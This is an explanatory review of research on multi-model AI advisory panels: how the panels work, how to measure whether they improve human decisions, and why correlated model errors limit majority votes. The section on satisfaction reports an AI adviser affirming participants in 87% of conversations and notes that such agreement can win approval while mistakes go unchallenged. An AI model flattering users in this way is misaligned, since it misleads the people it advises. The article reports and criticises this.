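# Whether multi-agent AI advisory systems improve the quality of human decisions

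## What an AI advisory panel is

An AI advisory panel is a group of two or more AI systems that a person consults about the same decision. The systems may answer separately, comment on one another's answers or argue with one another, and then the person decides. Most current panels consist of large language models (LLMs), such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which are trained on large amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary language.

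The principal is the person who receives the advice and makes the decision. An adviser is one AI system that gives the principal an answer, an argument or a criticism. Several advisers on one question form a panel, which most of the products call a "council". Some panels also have a chair, a model that merges the advisers' answers into one text. A doctor who puts a case to four chatbots and reads all the replies has a panel of four with no chair. If another model first merges the replies into one, that model is the chair.

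Researchers often describe these systems as "multi-agent". In the strict sense, an AI agent is a model that works through a task in several steps and has some choice over what to do next, such as whether to search the web or run code. Many papers in this field use the term more loosely, so that an adviser counts as an agent even if it is only a single call to a model with its own instructions.

AI advisory panels copy human practice. Patients ask for second opinions, and hospitals hold tumour boards, where specialists discuss one case together. Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues (2026) make this comparison for their own panels of models in *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology*.

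### One consultation, step by step

In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, released a small web application called LLM Council. Language Log's *LLM Council* (2025) reprinted his description the next day. According to VentureBeat's *A weekend vibe code hack by Andrej Karpathy quietly sketches the missing*, he built it over a weekend, largely with AI-written code, because he wanted company while reading books, and he promised no support for it. Researchers have adapted the code anyway, and its three stages are useful for understanding other panels.

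1. **First answers.** The principal types a question into what looks like an ordinary chat window. The program sends it to four models at once by way of OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to models from many companies. Karpathy's original list held Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic, Grok 4 from xAI, GPT-5.1 from OpenAI and Gemini 3.0 Pro from Google. Each model answers without access to the other answers.
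2. **Mutual ranking.** The program strips the models' names from the answers and sends them back to the panel. Each model assesses the answers for accuracy and insight and ranks them.
3. **Synthesis.** The chair, which was Gemini 3 in Karpathy's settings, receives the question, the answers and the rankings, and writes one final answer.

A panel of four therefore needs nine model calls for one question: four answers, four reviews and a synthesis.

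Misaghi and colleagues reused this code for eye medicine and described the middle stage in more detail. Their program labelled the four answers A to D, and each model listed the strengths and weaknesses of all four, including its own, before ranking them. The labels are meant to keep a model from favouring a famous name, but an answer's style can still reveal which model wrote it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*, removed model names in a similar way and note that any self-identifying phrases in the answers remained.

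### The commercial councils

Perplexity, which sells an AI search engine, introduced Model Council to subscribers of its Max plan in February 2026. According to CIOL's *Perplexity's Model Council aims to fix the model choice problem*, it sends a question to three models at the same time, for example Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0. A separate model then reviews the three answers, resolves conflicts where it can, and writes a single answer that marks where the models agreed and disagreed. CIOL mentions no stage in which the three models rank one another, so the merging model has only their answers to work from. Users are expected to move faster when the models agree and investigate further when they don't, but CIOL cites no test of this.

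Microsoft's version leaves more of the work to the principal. Researcher is an agent within Microsoft's Copilot assistant that searches the web and a user's work files and writes reports. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on the company's blog, announced a Model Council in which one OpenAI model and one Anthropic model each write a complete report. A third model, the "judge", writes a cover letter on where the reports agree, where they differ in magnitude, framing or interpretation, and what is unique to each. Users receive both reports with the letter. According to Microsoft's support page, they can choose one report or combine the two, and the feature is limited to Frontier, the company's early-access programme. When the two advisers disagree, there is no majority to follow, so the principal has to examine their reasons or pick a side.

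Researcher's default mode, Critique, also uses two models but gives the principal only one report, with no second opinion to compare it with. According to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*, GPT writes the draft and Claude then reviews its structure, completeness and citations before delivery.

### What the principal receives

A panel can hand over its work as separate verdicts, as an exchange of arguments or as one merged text.

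When advisers give separate verdicts, the principal sees what each one concluded, then counts and weighs the verdicts alone. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) used this form in an experiment at the University of Tokyo. Participants had to predict, for example, whether a person described in a short profile earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. They saw each adviser's prediction in turn, with a brief explanation. Microsoft's pair of full reports takes the same form at much greater length.

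In an exchange of arguments, the advisers respond to one another. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026) describes a panel for grading spoken examinations. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 first scored the same transcript independently. Each then received the other two models' complete scores, written reasons and quoted passages, and had to revise or reaffirm its own marks with evidence from the transcript. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out that seeing one another's scores led the models to converge on a shared wrong answer, although the models did cite particular passages when they argued for changes. Agreement in the second round may therefore be a result of the exchange. In debate, another format of this kind, two advisers argue for opposing answers and a person judges between them.

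When a panel merges its advisers' answers into one text, the principal doesn't have to compare them, but details can be lost. In a panel built by Wu and colleagues, three adviser models answer a research question. An "analyst" model sorts their claims, agreements, conflicts and calculations into notes, and a "writer" model composes the final answer from the question and the notes, without access to the original answers. Anything the analyst leaves out can return only if the writer supplies it from its own training. The merged answers met only 51.1% of the grading points that exactly one adviser had met. The system saves the notes, so a reviewer can trace where a detail was lost.

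Real products mix these forms. Perplexity's single answer keeps some signs of disagreement. But Misaghi and colleagues formatted the chair's answer exactly like an individual model's for a fair comparison, so its layout doesn't show whether the four advisers were unanimous or evenly split.

### Several models, or one model in several roles

The panels described so far draw their advisers from different companies. A simpler method is to give one model several roles in a single chat window. Duke University's *Using an AI Council to Improve Reasoning Verification and Decision Making* (2026) recommends a structured prompt with roles such as a sceptic, an implementation lead, an accessibility reviewer, a citation checker and a final synthesiser. It says the council improves the process around an answer and helps to organise expertise, but does not replace that expertise and cannot force a model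 to give true answers.

Roles can direct attention to matters that the first answer missed. But they do not change the model's training, so a factual error from that training can appear in the sceptic's reply as easily as in the first answer. Models from different developers may make different errors, though whether they do so often enough to justify combining them is an empirical question, and adding a weak model to a strong one lowers the average quality. Wu and colleagues cite work by Li and others that compared mixtures of different models with repeated answers from a single strong model and found that diversity and average quality have to be considered together.

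Many systems use several models but give one model more than one role. Wu and colleagues used three companies' models as advisers but a single model, Grok 4.6, as both analyst and writer. In Karpathy's settings, Gemini was both a panel member and the chair, so it helped judge its own first answer twice, once in each role.

### The judge-advisor experiment

Much of the evidence on how people use advice comes from the judge-advisor system, an experimental design that psychologists developed for human advisers in the 1990s. The "judge" is the human principal, not a judge model like those in commercial products. The judge makes a first judgment alone, receives advice, and then makes a final judgment.

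Typical tasks ask for a number. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* gives as examples the year in which the Suez Canal opened and a person's weight in a photograph, and notes that researchers have more recently replaced the human advisers with AI. For such tasks the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

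Suppose a participant first dates a canal to 1850, hears 1870 from an adviser and settles on 1856. The participant has moved 6 of the 20 years towards the advice, which gives the advice a weight of 0.3. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. If the two estimates are independent and about equally good, a weight near 0.5 would be sensible, because averaging cancels part of the error in each.

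People usually move less than that. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets from 17,296 people. Participants moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested expertise. Age, gender and culture made no detectable difference. Bailey and colleagues point out that when the description is wrong, people may waste good advice or give too much weight to bad advice.

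The weight of advice has two limitations that matter for panels. It is undefined when the adviser's estimate matches the judge's own, because the formula divides by zero, so it cannot measure how confirmation affects a person. It also does not fit yes-or-no decisions. Tsuchiya and Baba adapted the design to such decisions. Their 348 participants read a profile, made a prediction and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw the advice of one, three or five AI advisers, with a short attention check after each, and gave a final prediction and a new confidence rating. The predictions included whether a defendant would reoffend within two years and whether someone would want to meet a speed-dating partner again.

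The advisers in that experiment were decision trees rather than language models. A decision tree is a simple statistical model that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, and GPT-4o only put the trees' reasons into words. Tsuchiya and Baba chose trees that were each right on exactly 35 of 50 test cases but differed on individual cases. This kept the average quality of the advisers constant while the size of the panel changed. It also made the advisers more evenly matched than those on commercial panels, where one may be much better than the rest.

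The first judgment makes the design useful because it lets researchers tell whether a person who gives a correct final answer already knew it or took it from the adviser. They can then separate over-reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as accepting incorrect AI advice, from under-reliance, the rejection of correct advice. The procedure is somewhat artificial, because people seldom write down their own answer before they consult a chatbot. Doing so may also make them more reluctant to change that answer.

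### A better answer and a better decision

Most published results for councils concern the quality of the AI's text. In the study by Misaghi and colleagues, a council of four leading models correctly diagnosed 95.0% of 100 written eye cases, compared with an average of 90.8% for its members alone, and the share of potentially harmful answers fell from 22.5% to 10.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the responses against experts' reference answers, and no doctor used the council's advice to make a decision. Wu and colleagues also used a language model to grade their merged answers. Microsoft used one for grading too, and its announcement gives benchmark scores for Critique but not for Model Council.

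A reader may disagree with how the panel ranks answers. VentureBeat reported that when Karpathy read book chapters with his models, they consistently ranked GPT-5.1 first, but he found it "too wordy" and preferred Gemini.

The accuracy of the decision can differ more from the accuracy of the advice when the principal already has an opinion. Suppose a doctor alone would diagnose 90 of 100 cases correctly, a panel would get 95 right, and they would never both get the same case wrong. A doctor who always follows the panel gets 95 right, and one who gives way only when the panel is right gets all 100. But a doctor who holds firm in the ten cases where only the panel is right, and gives way in the five where it is wrong, gets 85 right, five fewer than with no advice.

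## How to tell whether a panel improved a decision

Whether a panel improved a decision depends on what the decision-maker would have decided without it. Nobody can observe this, because the same person can't face the same decision for the first time both with and without the advice. Researchers therefore collect many decisions under different conditions and compare the averages, ideally after assigning people to the conditions at random.

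### The four conditions of a fair test

A fair test uses the same cases in four conditions:

- the person alone
- the person with one AI adviser
- the person with the panel
- the panel without the person

If people do better with the panel than alone, AI advice has helped, but one adviser might have helped just as much. Comparing the panel with a single adviser shows what the extra advisers contributed. The single adviser has to be as good as the best one on the panel. Otherwise, people may do better with the panel only because it includes a better model. Tsuchiya and Baba avoided this problem by using equally accurate advisers.

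Comparing the panel alone with the panel and person together shows whether the person made the decision better or worse. To test the panel alone, researchers need a rule that turns its advice into a decision, such as taking a majority vote or the chair's answer. They should choose the rule before they see the results, so that they can't pick whichever one supports their conclusion.

People who work alone need the same chance to revise their answers as people who consult the panel. Someone who answers a question twice may correct a slip the second time without any advice, and if a study compares only first and final answers, that correction would look like an effect of the panel.

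Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, distinguish two kinds of success. "Human augmentation" means that people with AI do better than people alone. "Human-AI synergy" means that the combination does better than either alone. Without synergy, using only the better of the two could give a better result. Augmentation still matters where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation.

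### Accuracy and reliance in 100 cases

Final accuracy is the share of final decisions that are right. Sixteen of the 22 studies in the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reported it. But final accuracy doesn't show whether people accepted good advice, resisted bad advice or already knew the answer.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures that do. Both require the person to answer once before seeing the advice. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) concerns people who start out wrong, and relative self-reliance (RSR) concerns people who start out right:

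RAIR = cases in which the person switched to the AI's right answer / all cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI right

RSR = cases in which the person kept their own right answer / all cases in which the person was first right and the AI wrong

Suppose a person and a panel each answer 100 yes-or-no questions, and the person then sees the panel's answers and decides again. When the person was wrong and the panel was right, the person switches to the panel's answer half the time, which is a relative AI reliance (RAIR) of 0.5. When the person was right and the panel was wrong, the person keeps the original answer 60% of the time, which is a relative self-reliance (RSR) of 0.6.

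| Who was right at first | Cases | Person right in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 49 | 49 |
| Only the person | 15 | 9 |
| Only the panel | 26 | 13 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 71 |

The person alone gets 49 + 15 = 64 right, and the panel alone gets 49 + 26 = 75. With the panel's advice, the person gets 71 right, seven more than alone but four fewer than the panel, assuming that the person never abandons an answer the panel confirms. Someone who always recognised the better answer would get 49 + 15 + 26 = 90.

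By the same numbers, beating the panel would require RAIR to rise above 0.65 if RSR stayed at 0.6, or RSR to rise above 0.87 if RAIR stayed at 0.5.

Schemmer and colleagues leave out the cases where the person and the AI agree from the start (59 in this example), because nobody can tell whose judgment the person relied on. For a panel, the definitions also need a rule for split votes. Tsuchiya and Baba counted the majority's answer as the panel's, but that doesn't work for a panel of two advisers who disagree.

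In their own experiment, Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were fake. Some participants saw only the AI's verdict, while others also saw highlighting on the words behind it. RAIR was 29.6% without highlighting and 38.9% with it, a borderline result (p = 0.05), while RSR barely differed. Final accuracy was 53.9% without highlighting and 56.3% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accuracy alone would not have shown that people with highlighting were more willing to accept a correction.

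A single score for appropriate reliance can also mislead because, when most of the advice is right, anything that makes people more compliant will raise the score. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised such a score by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But people overrode incorrect advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, so the explanations didn't help them spot errors.

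It matters which advice a person follows, as well as how much. In the 100 cases, the person and the panel disagree 41 times. The person switches to the panel's answer in 19 of these, rightly in 13 and wrongly in 6. This gives a "switch fraction" of 46%, a measure that *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) includes alongside RAIR and RSR. But 19 switches could have led to anywhere from 53 to 83 right answers, depending on which cases the person switched in.

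Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate the two problems by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the available information. If that information were enough to settle all 41 disagreements, the ideal decision-maker would switch 26 times and get 90 right, or 83 if limited to 19 switches. The real person gets 19 fewer right than the ideal, 7 because they follow the panel too seldom and 12 because they follow it in the wrong cases. In practice the information is rarely that good, so the best attainable score is usually lower.

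The distinction affects what a designer should try. Guo and colleagues suggest that people who misjudge an AI's general reliability may need to see its past accuracy. People who cannot pick out its errors may need better explanations or more reason to think the case through.

This approach also avoids a contradiction in the usual way of counting errors. The person ends up agreeing with 16 of the panel's 25 wrong answers (64%) and rejects only 13 of its 75 right answers (17%). By the usual count, the person's main fault is overreliance, yet following the panel every time would have raised the score from 71 to 75.

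### Confidence, time and costly errors

A panel can also make a decision worse without changing the choice. In the ten cases where the panel confirms a wrong answer, the person is no less accurate than before but may feel much surer, and so may skip a check that would have caught the mistake.

Confidence is well calibrated if people are right in about 80% of the cases in which they feel 80% sure, and likewise at other levels. A common measure of the quality of such probabilities is the Brier score:

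Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between a person's confidence in an answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. A person who is 80% sure scores 0.04 when right and 0.64 when wrong. If a panel raises someone's confidence in a wrong answer from 60% to 90%, their score worsens from 0.36 to 0.81.

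The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well people's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Someone who gets 64 of 100 answers right and reports 64% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but those ratings don't help identify which answers to check. Their Brier score is 0.23, only slightly better than the 0.25 they would get by reporting 50% every time. Researchers should therefore also report how often people were right at each level of confidence.

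In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recorded probabilities before and after people used GPT-4 to answer difficult questions. In a second study, participants read answers from GPT-4 and then researched them online. They became more confident in the answers, even when those answers were wrong.

The time it takes to use a panel includes writing the question, waiting, reading the advice and checking it. If a panel adds ten minutes to each case, the person might have gained as much from ten minutes of their own research. In a strict test, people without the panel get the same amount of time, or the results at least include time alongside accuracy.

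Vaccaro and colleagues also ask researchers to report financial cost and the consequences of different errors, since rare mistakes in fields such as radiology can be extremely serious. In the 100 cases, the panel led the person to correct 13 wrong answers and to change 6 right answers to wrong ones. If the corrections only prevented unnecessary scans and the 6 new errors were missed tumours, the person would have done better without the panel.

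### Whether the person noticed the problem

Some panels review a plan or a draft instead of answering a question. Their output is a list of findings, each pointing out an error, an assumption or an uncertainty. Two measures describe how good the list is:

recall = real problems found / all real problems

precision = findings that are real problems / all findings

Suppose a business plan has ten real problems and a panel makes 20 findings. Eight findings each identify a different real problem, and the other 12 are false alarms. Recall is 0.8 (eight of the ten problems), and precision is 0.4 (eight of the 20 findings). A problem that several advisers point out counts only once towards recall.

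These figures describe the panel's list, so researchers must recalculate them for the findings the person accepts. If the person accepts five of the eight real problems and three of the false alarms, recall falls to 0.5 and precision rises to about 0.63. The other three real problems the panel found then have no effect on the decision.

Measuring recall requires a complete list of the real problems in a plan, which ordinary plans don't come with. Experts can draw up a list, but they may miss some problems. Researchers can also plant problems or hidden assumptions in the plan.

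A test could use two versions of a proposal for a second warehouse, with a sales forecast that assumes a large customer will renew its contract. In one version, an appendix mentions that the customer is talking to other suppliers. In the other, the customer has already renewed. Two groups of participants each read one version, decide whether to build, and estimate the probability that the warehouse will pay for itself. They then consult the panel and answer both questions again.

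Researchers can then check whether an adviser mentioned the contract, whether the participant listed it as a concern, and whether the decision or the probability changed. The warehouse may still be worth building even if the contract is uncertain, in which case it is enough to lower the probability or call the customer. If people grow just as doubtful when the contract is already safe, the panel has made them more cautious without helping them notice the assumption.

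Planted problems may be easier to find than natural ones, because researchers can only plant problems they have already thought of. A panel that finds most of the planted problems may still miss many of the problems in a real plan.

### What experiments with AI advice have found

Researchers have studied single AI systems for longer than they have studied panels. In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

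Overall, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues discuss a study that used AI systems that were right 73% of the time on each of several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score. When identifying birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

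Most of those experiments predate current language models. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) use AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI. By 26 October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers, which showed the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35).

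Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a measurement of the AI alone, so there is much less evidence on synergy than on augmentation. Results varied widely, and the averages combine speed, accuracy and creative quality. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which can be a sign that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. Neither meta-analysis reports a comparison of panels with single advisers.

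Even synergy doesn't prove that people can evaluate the advice. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people who chatted with a language model had outscored both the model and people working alone. They concluded that a simple strategy of answering when you know the answer and otherwise deferring to the model may explain part of this success. This strategy works only as long as people know some things that the model doesn't. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right, although harder questions may also have led to longer chats.

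### Why satisfaction is a poor measure

Asking people whether they liked the advice is much easier than finding out whether they decided well. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured both opinions and behaviour. Participants divided a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. Before deciding, some discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some received no advice. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

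Participants rated the AI far above the human advisers for rationality, trustworthiness and quality of advice, by about 0.9 standard deviations or more. But average donations did not differ by a statistically significant amount (£25.80 with AI advice, £28.30 with human advice and £30.40 with none). This shows that people can greatly prefer one source of advice without acting differently. The experiment can't show which group decided best, because no donation was objectively right.

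The AI may have received some of its high ratings because it agreed with participants. It affirmed what they were doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and people who found an adviser more sycophantic also tended to find it less manipulative. If users like a panel because it agrees with them, their satisfaction could rise while their mistakes go unchallenged.

People can also prefer a form of help that brings smaller gains. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played a bargaining game in groups of three, trading chips that had a different value for each player. In one game an AI adviser recommended moves, in another a coach commented on the player's planned move, and in another a delegate could make the move for the player. Players decided on each turn whether to use the help.

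When asked which they would want next time, 44% of participants chose the adviser and 19% chose the delegate. But only access to the delegate seemed to increase a group's total gains, by 8.4% of the maximum possible compared with groups in an earlier study without AI. The evidence is weak, since the p-value rose from 0.033 to 0.10 after correction for multiple comparisons. With the adviser, there was almost no increase.

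Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to a "human filter". When players kept control, they often changed or ignored the AI's proposals and returned to more cautious trades. In simulated games where AI played all three seats, groups achieved 59.5% of the possible gains, compared with 53.7% for people without AI. However, players had only 60 seconds for each proposal and spent more than ten of them waiting for the AI, so a decision-maker with more time might filter the advice better.

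### When nobody knows the right answer

Accuracy, RAIR and RSR all require a known right answer. Many decisions, such as whether to change careers or enter a new market, don't have one. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes this point about personal and moral advice, and cites evidence that people may examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. Researchers can still record whether a person changed their mind, but they need another standard to judge whether the change was an improvement.

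Experts can rate the decision and the reasons for it, as they do in some tests of managers' plans. Several experts should rate each decision independently, without knowing who had a panel. Agreement among them is some evidence that their rating is right, but they may share the same mistaken belief. They may also reward fluent writing. This is a particular problem when people copy a panel's text into their plans, because a plan can then earn a higher rating even though the panel didn't change what the person chose to do. Asking for a short summary in a fixed format would reduce this problem but leave out some detail.

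Researchers can also judge a decision by how the person made it. They can check immediately whether the person compared several options, looked for evidence against the favourite and noted what would change their mind, and luck doesn't affect the result. But a person can do all of this and still choose badly, and a panel can do most of it for them. In the donation study, the AI advisers offered more facts and gave reasons for their recommendations more often than the human advisers did, with no detectable effect on the amount donated.

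Later outcomes are closest to what the principal cares about, but a sound decision can turn out badly through bad luck, so researchers need many decisions to detect a difference. Outcomes may also take years to appear, and by then newer models will have replaced the advisers. The outcome of the rejected option usually remains unknown. For example, a company that turns down a job applicant never learns how well that person would have done.

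Researchers can't observe how a manager's decision would have turned out without the panel, but they can randomly assign panels to some managers and compare the average results of the two groups. To avoid waiting for the final results, they can ask managers for the probabilities of events in the next few months, such as whether a product will meet its first sales target, and measure the accuracy of these forecasts with a Brier score. This tests only part of the decision, because a manager may predict the sales correctly and still have picked the wrong product.

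## When several AI advisers are more accurate than one

The simplest way to combine several advisers' answers is by majority vote. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter. His result, now called Condorcet's jury theorem, is the main theoretical reason to expect a panel of AI models to be more accurate than one model. However, the theorem assumes that voters' mistakes are independent, and the mistakes of AI models are not.

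### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose three advisers answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 70% of the time. Their errors are independent, so a mistake by one makes a mistake by another neither more nor less likely. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

all three right = 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343

exactly two right = 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441

majority right = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

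The second line includes a 3 because any of the three advisers could be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, compared with 70% for one adviser. This rises to 83.7% with five such advisers and 90.1% with nine, and approaches 100% as the panel grows.

The theorem also implies that adding advisers lowers the majority's accuracy when each adviser is right less than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 35.2% of the time and a majority vote of five 31.7%. Models that do well on average can still fall below half on a particular kind of question, and on those questions a larger panel is wrong more often.

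The simple version also assumes that the advisers are equally accurate. Suppose one adviser is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 70% of the time, still with independent errors. The majority is then right 86.8% of the time, less often than the best adviser alone, because the two weaker advisers sometimes outvote it when it is right. Each of the weaker advisers would have to be right more than 75% of the time for the majority to be more accurate than the best adviser.

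### The effective number of advisers

A second opinion adds less than it seems to when advisers tend to be wrong on the same questions. The usual measure of this tendency is r, the correlation between two advisers' errors, averaged over all pairs. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always wrong on the same questions.

Count a wrong answer as 1 and a right one as 0, and average over the panel for each question. For k independent advisers with the same error rate, the variance of this average is 1/k of the variance for one adviser. With correlated errors, it is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of that variance. The effective number of advisers is the size of the independent panel that would have the same variance:

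effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If r is 0, the formula gives k, and if r is 1, it gives 1, however many advisers there are.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation was 0.391:

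effective number = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18

Nine models provided about as much information as two independent ones, and panels of five already averaged the equivalent of 1.96. A tenth or twentieth model would add little, because at a correlation of 0.391 the effective number of independent models cannot exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items (5.1%). If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% if the models had been independent. The majority answer was right on 72.0% of all items. Kohli estimates that independent models with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%.

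Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, since a third of the items came from those people disagreed about most. But the result doesn't depend on this one task. When the same models had to pick the better of two responses, their effective number was 2.0.

Kohli also tried more sophisticated ways of combining the votes, such as giving more weight to more accurate models. These methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and an equivalent panel of independent models, even when the methods had access to the right answers.

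### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random picks among the three wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. On a second set, where most questions had ten options, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

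Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A decision-maker who picks three leading models for their quality may therefore get three advisers that make many of the same errors. Choosing models from different companies does not guarantee different errors either. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

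Newer models show the same pattern. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, above the models' average of 74.6% but below the 90.5% of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the models' errors had been independent, a majority vote at the same average accuracy would have scored about 98%.

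When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues blame the vote's poor result on these shared errors. Differences in quality between the models must have contributed too, because the weakest model scored 0.577 and its vote counted as much as Gemini's.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues take this to mean that the models collectively have the necessary knowledge but that a vote can't identify the right answer. The figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because if 15 people who knew no law each guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

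### A ceiling on what a panel can achieve

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, studied how often 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all fail on the same question. When every adviser is wrong, neither a vote nor a program that picks one adviser for each question can produce the right answer. The share of such questions therefore limits how accurate these methods can be. A chair that writes its own answer could in principle exceed that limit.

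| Task | Models | Best single model | All models wrong | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 67 | 83.6% | 5.2% | 94.8% |
| Difficult programming problems | 18 | 82.5% | 7.9% | 92.1% |
| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 52 | 84.6% | 0% | 100% |

The counts behind these rates are small: 17 of 330 mathematics questions, 5 of 63 programming problems and none of 130 science questions.

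The clean result in science seems to come from the multiple-choice format. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the science questions and had the models write their own answers, every model failed on the same 10 (12.7%). People seldom give a chatbot four options to choose from, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how often every model on a panel will be wrong in ordinary use.

The average correlation of errors can't reveal this ceiling. Take two panels of three advisers and four questions:

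| Question | Wrong in panel A | Wrong in panel B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | Ann, Ben and Cy |
| 2 | Ann and Ben | Ann |
| 3 | Ann and Cy | Ben |
| 4 | Ben and Cy | Cy |

In both panels, each adviser is wrong on two questions, and any two advisers are wrong together on exactly one. All the correlations are therefore zero, and the formula gives both panels an effective number of three. Yet on every question at least one adviser in panel A is right, while panel B has one question that all its advisers get wrong. A majority vote does better in panel B, where it is right on three questions, than in panel A, where it is right on only one.

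Chen proves that the ceiling can differ in this way for any panel of three or more. In the mathematics test, standard statistical models fitted to the correlations predicted that all 67 models would fail together on about 2% of questions, less than half the actual rate.

Even gains below the ceiling are hard to achieve. Chen trained several programs to predict from a question's wording which model would answer it correctly. The best program achieved about 9% of the possible improvement over the single best model, which could be due to chance. When asked to choose, GPT-5 mini picked the same model every time.

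### Votes compared with the best adviser

A vote that beats a group's average member may still be worse than its best member. The eye-medicine council, for example, beat its members' average, but one member may have done as well as the council. As in tests with people, the fairer comparison is with the best single adviser.

*From Small to Large* (2026) reports such a comparison for 12 models on medical questions, and *BioEVAL* (2026) reports one on 359 bioengineering questions. *SLMJury* (2026) covers small models that judge whether an answer is correct. All three also report searching many possible panels for the one with the highest score.

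| Test | Panel | Best single model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, *From Small to Large* | All 12 models | 88.3% | 88.0% |
| Colombian law, Manrique and colleagues | All 15 models | 90.5% | 84.3% |
| Pairs of sentences, Kohli | All 9 models | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Medical questions, *From Small to Large* | Best 4 in hindsight | 88.3% | 89.4% |
| Bioengineering, *BioEVAL* | Best 5 in hindsight | 90.0% | 92.5% |
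| Judging answers, *SLMJury* | Best 3 in hindsight | 89.55% | 89.61% |

Panels that included every model beat the best single model by at most 0.2 points, a difference well within chance. Other panels did beat it, but part of their lead comes from being picked after the results were known. Trying hundreds of combinations on the same questions will turn up one that does well partly by luck, and it may not do as well on new questions.

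In *From Small to Large*, the best panel of four models was 1.1 percentage points more accurate than the best single model but cost 3.1 times as much. Using all 12 models cost 10.2 times as much as the best single model and scored slightly lower than the panel of four.

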